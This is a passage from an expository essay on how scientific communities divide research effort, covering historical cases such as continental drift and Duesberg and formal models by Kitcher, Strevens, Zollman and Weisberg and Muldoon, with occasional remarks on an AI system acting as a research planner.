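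These people kept continental drift respectable in some places, but they did not win the argument. The decisive evidence came largely from physicists and oceanographers, many of whom had set out to study something else. When lava cools, its iron minerals record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. In the 1950s, British groups led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn used such rocks to trace where the magnetic pole had apparently been in the past. European and North American rocks gave different tracks, which roughly coincided if the Atlantic had once been closed. Blackett had built his sensitive magnetometer to test his own theory about rotating bodies, and the theory had failed.

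The US Navy paid for much of the remaining research because it needed to understand the sea floor for submarine warfare. In the early 1950s Marie Tharp, a mapmaker at Columbia University's Lamont observatory, noticed a deep valley along the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. Her colleague Bruce Heezen at first dismissed it because it looked too much like evidence for continental drift. Around 1960 Harry Hess of Princeton suggested that new sea floor forms at such ridges and spreads outwards.

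In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge saw how to test whether the sea floor spreads from mid-ocean ridges. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed repeatedly, so a spreading floor should carry stripes of alternating magnetism, symmetrical about the ridge. Lawrence Morley in Canada had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper. In 1966 researchers at Lamont, where most senior scientists opposed continental drift, published a magnetic profile across a ridge in the South Pacific. The two halves of the profile were nearly mirror images. Within about two years most earth scientists in Britain and North America had changed their minds about drift.

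Distance and unusual local evidence therefore preserved this minority for forty years, until another discipline with its own funding vindicated it. More isolation would probably not have helped, because Du Toit and Holmes had published their arguments and the field lacked data from the ocean floor. The Navy kept detailed depth charts secret, so Tharp and Heezen had to publish drawings of the terrain instead of contour maps. In this case, sharing more would probably have brought agreement sooner.

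Greater willingness to test drift might also have helped. Šešelja and the philosopher Erik Weber argued in 2012 that geologists were irrational to dismiss drift as unworthy of pursuit, a weaker charge than saying they should have believed it. Radomski and colleagues count drift among the few good hypotheses that a whole field neglected, but they do not think the cause was misleading results spreading too widely. They suspect that clear examples of that kind of failure may be hard to find in the history of science.

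### Dissenters who were wrong

Carey's career shows why stubbornness should not be admired too much. He was right about continental drift, but he was just as persistent in defending his later belief that the continents had separated because the Earth was expanding. He held that view until he died in 2002, decades after nearly all geologists had accepted plate tectonics.

Famous cases can show how a minority survived, but not how often minorities are right or how often fields lose good ideas. Suppose that a hundred minorities hold out against the consensus in their fields and five are right. Historians will write mostly about those five, and readers who know only their stories will think that dissent nearly always deserves protection. Historians also have no vindication to write about when a field drops a correct hypothesis and nobody revives it.

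Peter Duesberg had most of the qualities that people admire in Marshall. A distinguished virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, he argued from 1987 that HIV was harmless and that AIDS came from drug use and, later, from the medicines used to treat it. He kept publishing despite near-universal disagreement. Other researchers tested his claim. In 1995, Sarah Darby and colleagues reported on British haemophiliacs, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. Among those with severe haemophilia, the infected were by then dying at about ten times the rate of the uninfected.

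In 2000 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, invited Duesberg and other dissenters to join an advisory panel on AIDS. Mbeki's government then delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005 and led to about 35,000 babies being born with HIV. They compared the treatment South Africa provided with what it could feasibly have provided, using Botswana and Namibia as a guide.

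Nearly all of this harm arose because a government based treatment policy on a minority hypothesis that had already failed its tests, much as Soviet officials had done with Lysenko's. Very little came from letting Duesberg do research or publish. A field can safely let a few people investigate an unpopular idea for a long time, provided that patients' treatment does not depend on it.

### What happens to a field after a star scientist dies

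Picking cases before knowing how they turned out is one way to avoid the problem of chosen anecdotes. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) did this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, whose title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. They listed 12,935 leading life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes and academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61.

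The team started with the papers each star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, they defined a subfield as the articles that PubMed's software rates as similar to it in content. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around similar papers by living stars of about the same age. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before the star's death, so a difference that appeared afterward was probably due to the death.

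After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The gap kept widening, and after five years these newcomers' increase had fully offset the co-authors' decline. The newcomers' output grew most among the most cited papers, rising by about 38% in the top 1% by citations, with no clear change in the bottom quarter.

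Most of these newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions but drew on more recent research from elsewhere and cited less of the subfield's own literature. Azoulay and colleagues found few signs that the stars had been keeping them out. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a grant review panel, and only three had edited a journal. The effect was larger where the star had been more eminent, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with a famous scientist. It also seemed larger where the star's co-authors held few influential posts, although that comparison is less certain.

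This is better evidence than any single story could provide that one dominant person can narrow what a field works on without giving orders. It does not show that the stars were wrong, because the newcomers mostly added ideas rather than overturning the old ones, and citations are only a rough guide to whether a paper is correct. The data also come only from the life sciences, where most laboratories are small. In a field that depends on a few expensive machines, insiders might well take the star's place.

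In an earlier version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to stay in charge of their fields "a bit too long". By 2019 they were more cautious and declined to draw any lesson for policy. A dominant scientist may help a young field by giving it shared methods, and the hope of becoming dominant may encourage people to take risks. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, so their papers in the dead scientist's field replaced papers they would otherwise have written in other fields.

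## The central planner in models of the division of labour, since 1990

Researchers mostly choose their own projects. Nobody assigned Alexander du Toit to defend continental drift, or told the newcomers to enter a field after its star scientist had died. Modellers compare researchers' choices with those a central planner would make. Human science has no such planner, but an AI system that ran most research would be one.

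### Kitcher's philosopher-monarch

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked readers to imagine being a "philosopher-monarch" who could judge the merits of every theory without error and tell every scientist what to work on. His example was set in the 1780s, when chemists were choosing between Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. He imagined that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 on the morning of 23 April 1787, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist followed the evidence, the whole profession would change sides as soon as the news arrived. The monarch would prefer some chemists to switch more slowly, because with so small a margin both theories deserved more work.

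Perhaps all the chemists could believe the better-supported theory while some worked on the other. Kitcher replied that a chemist who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to work on a theory that is probably false, since it will probably lead her to more falsehoods. Doing so makes sense only if she cares whether the whole group succeeds and can count on colleagues to pursue the likelier theory. Kitcher called this an altruistic ideal and thought it rather different from what philosophers had usually meant by rationality.

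Kitcher's main model is about methods rather than theories. A group of chemists wants to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which works from the pattern X-rays make when they pass through a crystal, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. They all agree that an individual has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use that method. Kitcher wrote that "They are still working on the problem," because in his story only model-building could have solved it.

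### A hundred chemists and two methods

Kitcher gives each method a *return function*, which gives the chance that the method will produce the answer if a given number of people use it. The chance is zero with no workers, rises as more join, and levels off at a ceiling. One of his functions is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the ceiling, n is the number of workers, and k determines how quickly the chance approaches p as n increases.

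Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the ceiling is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that at most one method can succeed. The field's chance of success is then the sum of the two:

0.6(1 − e^(−0.05n)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−0.05m)), where n + m = 100.

With all 100 chemists on X-rays, the chance of success is 0.60, almost exactly the ceiling. Moving one of them to model-building lowers the X-ray effort's chance by about 0.0002 and raises model-building's by about 0.015. The planner therefore keeps moving chemists until one more would add the same amount to either method, which economists call equalising marginal returns. This happens when 0.6e^(−0.05n) = 0.3e^(−0.05m), which gives 57 chemists on X-rays, 43 on models, and a 0.83 chance of success.

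A planner would sometimes assign everyone to the same method. If there were only ten chemists, all ten should use X-rays, because that method's chance of success would still be far from levelling off as chemists joined. Kitcher found that dividing the workers is better when there are many of them, when each method's chance of success rises quickly as workers join, or when the methods' maximum chances of success are close.

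He then imagined a neighbouring country whose chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so each chemist's chance of winning with that method falls as more people use it. If all 100 use X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of winning, but the first to switch to models has a chance of about 1.5%. Others follow until the split is 72 to 28, when nobody can gain by switching and the field's chance of success is 0.81.

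| How the chemists are divided | X-rays | Models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the likelier method | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Everyone competes for the prize | 72 | 28 | 0.81 |
| A well-informed planner decides | 57 | 43 | 0.83 |
| A planner who puts the model-building ceiling at 0.01 decides | 91 | 9 | 0.70 |

Too many prize-seekers choose X-rays because each considers her share of a method's total chance of success, not how much she would add to it. At a split of 72 to 28, one more chemist would add over four times as much to model-building as to X-rays. The resulting loss is small, and selfish chemists do far better than high-minded ones.

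Competition works less well when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, so that progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Kitcher models this with a second return function. If either method needs 30 people to reach its ceiling, a planner can give both enough people and achieve a 0.90 chance of success. But if all 100 chemists start on X-rays, a lone chemist who switches cuts her chance of the prize from 0.6% to 0.1%, so nobody switches. Eight who switch together raise their chances slightly, and others then have reason to follow until about 33 are building models. Kitcher concluded that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can help, because the head of a laboratory can move a whole team at once.

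### Strevens and the priority rule

Scientists usually give all the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first, even if a rival was only days behind. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explained this priority rule as a way of allocating effort. According to *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021), he defines the rule as giving scientists credit only for what they achieve, however hard they work, and counting only the first discovery as an achievement.

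Strevens, unlike Kitcher, allows both research programmes to succeed, but the second success is worth little because society already has the answer. If the two methods in the example succeed or fail independently, the best split shifts to about 63 people on X-rays and 37 on model-building, and the chance that at least one method works is 0.68. Model-building gets fewer people than before because some of its successes would only repeat what the X-ray group had found.

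*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes another of Strevens's reward schemes, Marge, which pays each scientist according to how much she adds to her own project's chance of success. Marge does not account for repetition, so it would leave the chemists at 57 to 43. Under the priority rule, each chemist also has to consider that the other group may succeed first. This risk is greater for the model-builders, whose rivals are more likely to succeed, so the rule moves people towards X-rays, as the planner would want. In this example, even the full move from 57 to 63 raises the chance of success by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Nearly all the benefit comes from rewarding people for joining a less crowded project, which many schemes would do.

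Kitcher wanted to show that ambition can be useful to science. Strevens made the stronger claim that the priority rule's usefulness explains why science has it. The models support Kitcher's claim better, because a rule can be useful without existing for that reason. The sociologist Robert Merton had earlier suggested that scientists defend priority because they regard discoveries as a kind of property. In *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016), Zollman used an economic model to test whether the desire for credit makes scientists work harder and divides them well among projects, and he reached mixed conclusions.

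Models in which scientists compete for credit also require every scientist to know what every other scientist is doing, as Weisberg (2010) points out in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*. This may be true of a small field, and Muldoon and Weisberg accepted that it was true of the search for the structure of DNA, which inspired Kitcher's story. They doubted that it was true in general and ran simulations to see how much the assumption mattered.

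They scattered 500 simulated scientists over a surface on which distance represented difficulty of communication. The scientists were rewarded under the Marge scheme and chose between two projects with equal ceilings, the harder of which needed more people. When everyone could see everyone, most chose the harder project, which was the right choice. When each could see only about half as far, most chose the easier one. When they could see less than about 30% as far, nobody chose the harder project. This is because a scientist who sees few colleagues behaves as if the field were small, and in a small field the easier project is the right choice.

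In the example of the ten doctors, hearing less from colleagues kept a good treatment in use. The doctors in the cycle lacked one another's results, while Muldoon and Weisberg's scientists, who did worse with less information, did not know who was working on what. A field could publish a full list of its projects and still delay sharing their results. A planner does not have the scientists' problem, because it made the assignments.

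Another weakness, which Rubin and Schneider found, is that no committee hands out most scientific credit. Individual scientists credit the first person they hear made a discovery, and whoever most of them credit becomes famous for it. For example, in 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Few people noticed, and John Bell got the credit after finding it independently in 1964. When more than one scientist made the same discovery in Rubin and Schneider's simulations, the better-connected one usually got the credit. When newcomers chose a research programme partly by how likely people like them were to get credit there, a field that had started with the best division of labour quickly moved away from it.

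The biologist Carl Bergstrom describes a simple model in which scientists who set their own rewards take too few risks, because they cannot observe how hard a colleague worked on a project or how risky it was. A planner whose researchers were copies of one AI system might be able to observe both.

### Choosing which questions to study

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, the planner divides people among ways of answering a fixed question. Carnehl and Schneider (2024), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, model the choice of question. They place all possible questions along a line and assume that neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. They model the answers as a Brownian motion, a random path that becomes harder to predict further from a known point. Each discovery therefore also improves society's guesses about nearby questions. A discovery close to existing knowledge adds little, while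 a very distant one leaves a gap in which guesses are poor, so the most valuable discoveries lie in between.

Carnehl and Schneider find that researchers choose questions too close to existing knowledge and too often fail to answer them. A planner could improve matters by paying one researcher to attempt a *moonshot*, a question far from anything known. The answer is worth less at first than an ordinary discovery, but later researchers can fill the gap with known answers on both sides to guide them. Moonshots are worthwhile if the planner is patient and the cost of research is neither very low nor very high.

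Gans (2025), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, removed the cost of research and found that the planner no longer wanted moonshots. In his model, a discovery at distance d beyond the edge of knowledge is worth d − d²/(6q) for distances up to 4q, where q is the level of uncertainty at which a guess stops being useful. The best step is therefore 3q, which is worth 1.5q, and two such steps are worth 3q. A moonshot to 6q is worth only about 1.15q, and the next researcher can add about 1.85q by answering the question halfway along. The total is again 3q because society ends up with the same answers, but part of the benefit arrives later.

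The case for the moonshot depends on research taking effort. The answer halfway across that gap is half as uncertain as one 3q beyond the edge, so it is easier to find, but the researcher who created the gap gets no reward for making later work easier. If AI greatly reduced the effort research takes, this reason for having a planner would weaken.

Gans also found that, without costs, researchers and the planner agree on whether to push outwards or fill gaps. They differ only about where to work inside a long gap, such as one between two disciplines, where the planner would move researchers slightly closer to the middle. But researchers spend too much time filling gaps if citations give them a lot of credit for contributions they share with others. Neither model includes rival answers to the same question, so both are more useful for deciding how adventurous research should be than for preventing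 premature convergence.

### When the planner is wrong

A planner with the same information as its researchers, and the power to direct them, can do at least as well as they would by themselves, because it can order the division of labour they would have reached, or a better one if it sees one. This applies to both a ministry and a superintelligent AI. But it is true by definition, so it is no evidence about whether a real planner would have the right information.

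The planner in the example knows both return functions exactly and shares the chemists' goal, and the chemists obey it. If it instead wrongly believed that the model-building ceiling was 0.01, it would send 91 chemists to X-rays and 9 to models, and the field's true chance of success would drop to 0.70. If it put the ceiling at 0.004 or below, it would send nobody to models, and the chance would be 0.60. The larger error is also harder to correct, because nine model-builders might make enough progress to change the planner's mind, but with none, nobody would learn anything more about the method.

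A planner that recognised it knew nothing about the ceilings might split the chemists evenly. It would reach 0.826, almost as good as the best possible 0.830. In this example, a planner that was confident but wrong about the ceilings would do much worse.

Chemists who compete for the prize can be wrong too. If all 100 believe that the model-building ceiling is 0.01, none of them builds models, and the field does worse than it would under a planner with the same false belief. But if 72 believe this and 28 know the true figure, those 28 switch to models and the field reaches 0.81, the same as if nobody had been wrong. Disagreement protects the field when its members can act on it. A planner could use the disagreement as well. If it averaged the estimates of all 100 chemists, it would send 31 to models and reach 0.82. The field is at risk if the planner relies on one estimate, or if its researchers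 all learned theirs from the same source.

Obeying the planner helps only when the planner is right. If 20 of the 91 chemists whom the planner wrongly assigned to X-ray work had secretly built models instead, the field's chance of success would have risen from 0.70 to 0.81. Soviet wheat breeders did something similar when they kept using genetics while claiming to follow Lysenko.

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when a method produces one. This is reasonable for the structure of a molecule but not for the ten doctors' treatment. His model of rival theories makes a similar assumption, that only a true theory can overcome all its difficulties. Dividing the field is then better than backing the favourite if

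p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its present difficulties if enough people work on it. The value u₁ comes from having had everyone work on the true theory from the start, and the smaller value u₂ comes from settling the question after dividing the field. If Lavoisier's chemistry has a probability of 0.51 and its rival 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02 × u₁, so the field should almost certainly divide. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.8 × u₁, and putting everyone on the more probable theory will often be better. Kitcher admitted that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible, and so can a powerful patron, as Lysenko's career showed.

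### Knowledge that is hard to centralise

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central office could not plan an economy well, because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. Polanyi thought the same of science. Hayek's argument is stronger for economies, because people can roughly infer from prices what others know about shortages and surpluses. Hypotheses have no prices, and scientific credit is a poor substitute.

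Still, the history of ulcers gives the objection some support. In 1979 a planner who estimated the prospects of the bacterial hypothesis from published papers would probably have put them close to zero because of Palmer's survey. The samples that suggested otherwise were in Robin Warren's laboratory in Perth.

Some knowledge of this kind is scattered only because nobody has written it down or shared it. If the researchers were copies of one AI system, the allocator could read all their records, which would remove much of the difficulty. The allocator might also get franker reports, because a copy with no career might lack a human laboratory head's reason to exaggerate the prospects of her own method. Skills that people cannot put into words would be harder to collect, at least where human technicians still did the practical work.

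An allocator cannot collect knowledge that nobody has yet produced, however fast it reads. Before Easter 1982, for example, nobody knew that Marshall's bacteria needed more than two days to grow.

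## How sharing less led model scientists to the truth more often, 1998–2010

Chance could mislead the ten doctors, unlike Kitcher's chemists, who would know a right answer when they found it. Two economists built a model of the doctors' problem in the 1990s. Zollman introduced the model to the philosophy of science in 2007 and used it to find what is now called the Zollman effect.

### Neighbours and a royal family

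Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, asked how the pattern of contacts in a society affects what its members learn. Among other examples, they considered farmers who choose each season between a familiar crop and a new one. Each farmer plants the crop she expects to do better that season, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule using only her own harvests and her neighbours'. If a neighbour changes crops, she does not infer that the neighbour knows something. Bala and Goyal simplified the farmers' reasoning in these ways to keep the mathematics manageable and to isolate the effect of the network.

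They proved that everyone in a connected society gets the same average payoff in the long run. A society is connected if news can travel between any two people through a chain of neighbours. If one farmer kept getting better harvests than her neighbour, the neighbour would notice and eventually copy her. So if one crop is better than the other, everyone ends up planting the same crop, though it may be the worse one.

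In *Learning from Neighbors*, an earlier version of the article, Bala and Goyal (1996) showed that even an infinite number of people can settle on the worse option. In their example, people stand in an endless line, and each sees the neighbour on either side plus the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal called the Royal Family. The known option succeeds half the time. Suppose the new option succeeds 60% of the time, but people know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. Everyone starts with a credence between 0.5 and 0.69 that the rate is 60%, so everyone tries the new option once.

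The chance that all five royals fail is 1% (0.4⁵). If they do, an ordinary person sees five failures and at most three successes, her own and her two neighbours'. She therefore sees at least two more failures than successes, which is enough to push her credence below one half. Everyone goes back to the known option and never tries the new one again, even though an infinite number of people have just tried it and 60% of them succeeded.

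Without the Royal Family, the same line of people is certain to settle on the better option. Bala and Goyal attributed this to *local independence*. Two people are locally independent if there is nobody they both see. Suppose N locally independent people favour the better option at the start, and each has at least a chance λ of never giving it up. The chance that all N give it up is then at most (1 − λ)ᴺ, which shrinks rapidly as N grows. If even one of them persists, everyone else eventually copies her. With a Royal Family, no two people are locally independent, so the guarantee no longer holds.

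A finite society always has some chance of failing, because everyone might be unlucky at once. When Bala and Goyal simulated people in a ring with no Royal Family, the chance of failure fell roughly exponentially as the ring grew.

### Zollman's scientists

In Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the agents are scientists and the options are rival methods or theories. A success occurs when a scientist applies a theory and it works, as when a treatment helps a patient. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) describes the model step by step. Like the ten doctors, the scientists choose between an established method that works half the time and a new one that works either slightly more or slightly less often. Each scientist is myopic and starts with a random credence that the new method is better.

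In each round, every scientist applies her chosen method a fixed number of times, sees her own results and her neighbours', and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. A simulation ends when everyone has returned to the old method, so no more evidence can arrive, or when everyone is so confident in the new one that they are very unlikely to abandon it.

Zollman made the problem very hard by setting the new method's possible success rates at 50.1% and 49.9%. The true rate was 50.1%. Suppose a scientist with a credence of 0.6 in the true rate applies the new method 1,000 times and succeeds 490 times. Her odds start at 1.5. Each success multiplies them by 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004, and each failure divides them by the same number. After 20 more failures than successes, her odds are about 1.38 and her credence is 0.58. A thousand trials barely change her credence because the two hypotheses predict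 nearly the same results.

In 2010 Zollman published a more general version, in which neither method's success rate is known and each could be anything from 0 to 1. A scientist's beliefs about a method are a *beta distribution*, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) suggests thinking of α as the successes she has seen and β as the failures. Her best estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After n further trials with s successes, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s.

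Zollman drew each scientist's starting values of α and β at random between 0 and 4, so her initial opinion of a method carried no more weight than the results of eight trials. The two methods' true success rates were 0.5 and 0.499. Each scientist ran 1,000 trials a round for 10,000 rounds, and Zollman then checked whether all the scientists had settled on the better method.

Suppose a scientist starts with α = 3 and β = 1 for one method, an estimate of 0.75, and with α = 1 and β = 3 for another, an estimate of 0.25. She uses the first method 1,000 times and succeeds 490 times. Her new values are α = 493 and β = 511, an estimate of 0.491. One round of results has almost entirely replaced her initial estimate for the first method, but her estimate for the second is still 0.25. She will keep that estimate for good, however wrong it is, unless a neighbour tries the second method. An underestimate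 can therefore last indefinitely, while an overestimate tends to be corrected because she acts on it and gets worse results than she expected.

### What the simulations found

Zollman compared the cycle, the wheel and the complete network. In both versions of the model, scientists in the cycle reached the truth most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network.

These three patterns might not have been typical, so Zollman also simulated every possible network of up to six scientists. On average, networks with a larger share of the possible links reached the truth less often.

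An example with seven scientists in a complete network shows how a community can abandon the better method. In the first round, four of them try the better method and three try the worse one. The four have slightly bad luck and succeed 1,970 times in 4,000, a rate of 0.4925. Results at least this bad happen about one time in six. The three succeed 1,497 times in 3,000, exactly the expected rate of 0.499.

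Everyone sees all 7,000 trials, which outweigh anyone's initial opinion, so all seven choose the worse method. Their estimate of the better method stays near 0.4925 because nobody is using it. They will return to it only if their estimate of the worse method falls below 0.4925, which becomes less likely as trials of the worse method accumulate. In a cycle, a scientist with better luck might have kept using the better method, as doctor C did.

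The cycle is more accurate but much slower. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports runs of the 2007 model with 100 scientists. The complete network took 20 rounds on average to agree and was right 99.12% of the time. The cycle was right every time but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long, to remove a failure rate of less than 1%. If the methods were treatments, many patients would have received the worse one in the meantime. The cycle's advantage was larger in smaller groups, and later tests showed that it vanished when the methods differed more.

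*Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) reports a related harm in a model where sharing information freely could leave cooperative, ideally rational agents with less accurate beliefs.

### How often a good treatment gets lost

A small example, separate from Zollman's simulations, shows why sharing can hurt a group whose members all reason correctly. Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients, and a myopic doctor has a credence of 0.8 that it does and 0.2 that it cures only 40%. Her odds against the treatment are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. She gives it up if those odds reach 1, meaning her credence has fallen to one half.

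Each cure multiplies her odds against the treatment by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 3/2. These multipliers are *likelihood ratios*: the probability of the result if the treatment is bad, divided by its probability if the treatment is good. Because the treatment really is good, 60% of results are cures. The average multiplier is therefore

0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.

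So the expected value of her odds after the next patient is the same as her current odds, although a rise and a fall may not be equally likely. This holds whatever the numbers are, because multiplying each result's true probability by its likelihood ratio cancels the true probability and leaves the result's probability under the false hypothesis, and those probabilities add up to 1. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*.

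Now imagine a large number of doctors who all start where she did and work alone. When a doctor gives up the treatment, her odds stay where they were at that moment. The average odds across all the doctors start at 0.25 and remain there. Every doctor who has given up has odds of at least 1, and nobody's odds can be negative. If more than a quarter of the doctors had given up, the average would be above 0.25. The chance that any one of them ever gives up is therefore at most

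0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

This result is a special case of Ville's inequality (1939), which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) sets out. D. Kerridge published the version for Bayesian credences in 1963, and Fowlie's *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (2021) gives a short proof of it. The bound holds whatever rule the doctor uses to decide when to stop.

The true chance is usually somewhat lower, because the last result tends to push the odds past the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gap. If this doctor updates after every patient, she gives up once failures outnumber cures by four. Her odds are then about 1.27, and her chance of ever giving up is 0.25/1.27, or about 0.20.

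Six doctors who all start at 0.8 and share every result always have the same credence, so they act like one doctor with six times as many patients. The bound does not depend on the number of patients, so the chance that all six give up is still at most 0.25. If they never communicate, each gives up independently, and the chance that all six do is at most 0.25⁶, or about 0.0002.

A ring of six falls in between. Two doctors on opposite sides of the ring hear from entirely different people, so they are locally independent in Bala and Goyal's sense. The group loses the treatment only if both give up, which has a probability of at most 0.25², or about 0.06.

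| Contact among the six doctors | Chance that all six give up the better treatment | Do they end up agreeing? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | At most 0.25 | Yes, quickly |
| Each hears two neighbours | At most 0.06 | Yes, more slowly |
| Nobody hears anyone | At most 0.0002 | Often not |

These are upper limits, so they cannot prove that one network does better than another, but they fit the ranking Zollman found in his simulations.

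The bound on any one doctor's chance of giving up is the same whether she shares everything or works alone, so on average at most one and a half of the six give up either way. If they share everything, all six give up or none do, whereas if they work alone, one or two typically give up while the rest go on gathering evidence. That evidence would bring back the doctors who gave up, but without any contact they never hear it, and their patients stay on the worse treatment. The group does best with enough contact for encouraging results to spread eventually, but not so much that one unlucky run of results reaches everyone at once.

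Sharing also lets a group make its mistake sooner. Suppose ten scientists in Zollman's 2007 model all start with a credence of 0.6 in the new method. If they pool their first 10,000 trials, there is about one chance in nine that all ten abandon it after the first round. In a cycle, each scientist sees only 3,000 trials, and her chance of abandoning it after that round is about one in forty.

Zollman stressed that all of this requires evidence to depend on what people choose to try. Suppose a foreign health service kept using the new treatment and published its results every year. Doctors who had given the treatment up would keep learning about it, and their credence would climb back towards 1 as the results accumulated. The figure of 0.25 would then be an upper limit only on the chance of a temporary mistake, and doctors who shared more would correct that mistake faster. Feyerabend had already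 criticised philosophers for assuming that facts are available whichever theories people pursue.

The models also fix each method's success rate, though Zollman acknowledged that a theory can run out of problems it can solve and that one success can lead to others. He made his scientists myopic partly because science rewards current success and partly because each scientist would prefer to leave risky exploration to her colleagues. More patient scientists might behave differently, a possibility researchers explored in later models.

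### Stubborn scientists

If communities fail because they drop the better method too quickly, making scientists harder to persuade might solve the problem without withholding any results. Popper had defended the dogmatic scientist for a similar reason. Zollman tested this in 2010 by starting α and β at much higher values, which gave the scientists' initial opinions more weight.

Suppose two scientists both think a method works half the time. One starts with α and β at 2, and the other starts with both at 2,000. Each then sees 480 successes in 1,000 trials. The first scientist's estimate falls to 0.480, and the second's falls only to 0.496.

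Zollman simulated groups of seven scientists and gradually raised the maximum starting value of α and β. With a maximum of 1,000, the results were much the same as with a maximum of 4. At about 3,000, the three networks did equally well, though slightly worse than the cycle had done with open-minded scientists. Above that, the order reversed, and the complete network did by far the best.

The scientists in these simulations were quite stubborn, but not absurdly so. With a maximum of 7,000, a scientist's initial opinion of a method carried, on average, the same weight as 7,000 trials, the number the whole group ran in one round.

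Bala and Goyal had found a similar benefit from strong convictions. Even with a Royal Family, an infinite society can be made almost certain to learn the truth if its members' initial beliefs are varied enough. This requires that, for any degree of confidence short of certainty, someone is at least that confident in the correct hypothesis. Someone confident enough can keep trying the better option despite the Royal Family's unlucky results, until the others are persuaded.

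Stubbornness stopped the complete network from abandoning the better method too soon, but it made the cycle very slow to agree. Suppose a scientist uses the worse method, whose success rate she correctly estimates at 0.499, and one of her neighbours uses the better one. If she starts with α = 2 and β = 4 for the better method, an estimate of one third, and her neighbour's results are average, she will change her mind after about 1,000 trials, or one round. If she starts with α = 2,000 and β = 4,000, her estimate is the same, but she will need about a million trials, or 1,000 rounds. In a complete network where all six colleagues use the better method, she would need only about 170 rounds. In a cycle, she may also have to change her own mind before the neighbour on her other side sees any evidence for the better method.

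Most of the failures among the stubborn scientists in the cycle and the wheel were cases where they still disagreed when Zollman stopped the simulation after 10,000 rounds. He described such diversity as lasting indefinitely, which is probably too strong, since the reasoning behind Bala and Goyal's theorem suggests that the scientists would eventually agree. But each scientist had already carried out ten million trials, so Zollman reasonably counted their disagreement as failure.

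He also tracked how varied the scientists' choices were from round to round. With open-minded scientists, the complete network lost its variety so fast that its line barely shows on his graph, while the cycle and the wheel stayed varied much longer. With stubborn scientists, all three networks stayed varied for a long time, but the complete network began to settle as evidence accumulated.

Zollman concluded that a community needs *transient* diversity and that diversity has no value of its own in problems like these. Either limited communication or stubbornness can maintain this diversity, but a community with both may never stop disagreeing. He suggested that if doctors had been both uninformed and dogmatic about ulcers, they might still be arguing about whether acid or bacteria caused them.

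## Searching a landscape of approaches, since 2007

Zollman's scientists chose between two methods, and they learned nothing about one by working on the other. Researchers often have many more approaches, and similar approaches tend to give similar results. Some modellers therefore put the approaches on a map. Each place represents an approach, and its height represents the value of what a researcher would find by using it. Researchers walk around looking for high ground, but they cannot see the whole map. Philosophers call this kind of map an *epistemic landscape*. The idea comes from the biologist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 drew the fitness of different genotypes as heights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

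### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, introduced one of the first such models in philosophy. Their landscape covers a topic about broad enough for a specialised conference, such as how young children pretend. An approach combines a research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Scientists in the model learn about the landscape only by exploring it, and a discovery leaves more to find nearby. Kitcher's chemists, by contrast, knew each method's prospects in advance and were finished once somebody had the answer.

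The map is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, and a scientist who walks off one edge reappears at the opposite one. It has two hills on a flat plain, and the approaches on the plain are worth nothing. The scientists start at random places on the plain and follow one of three rules.

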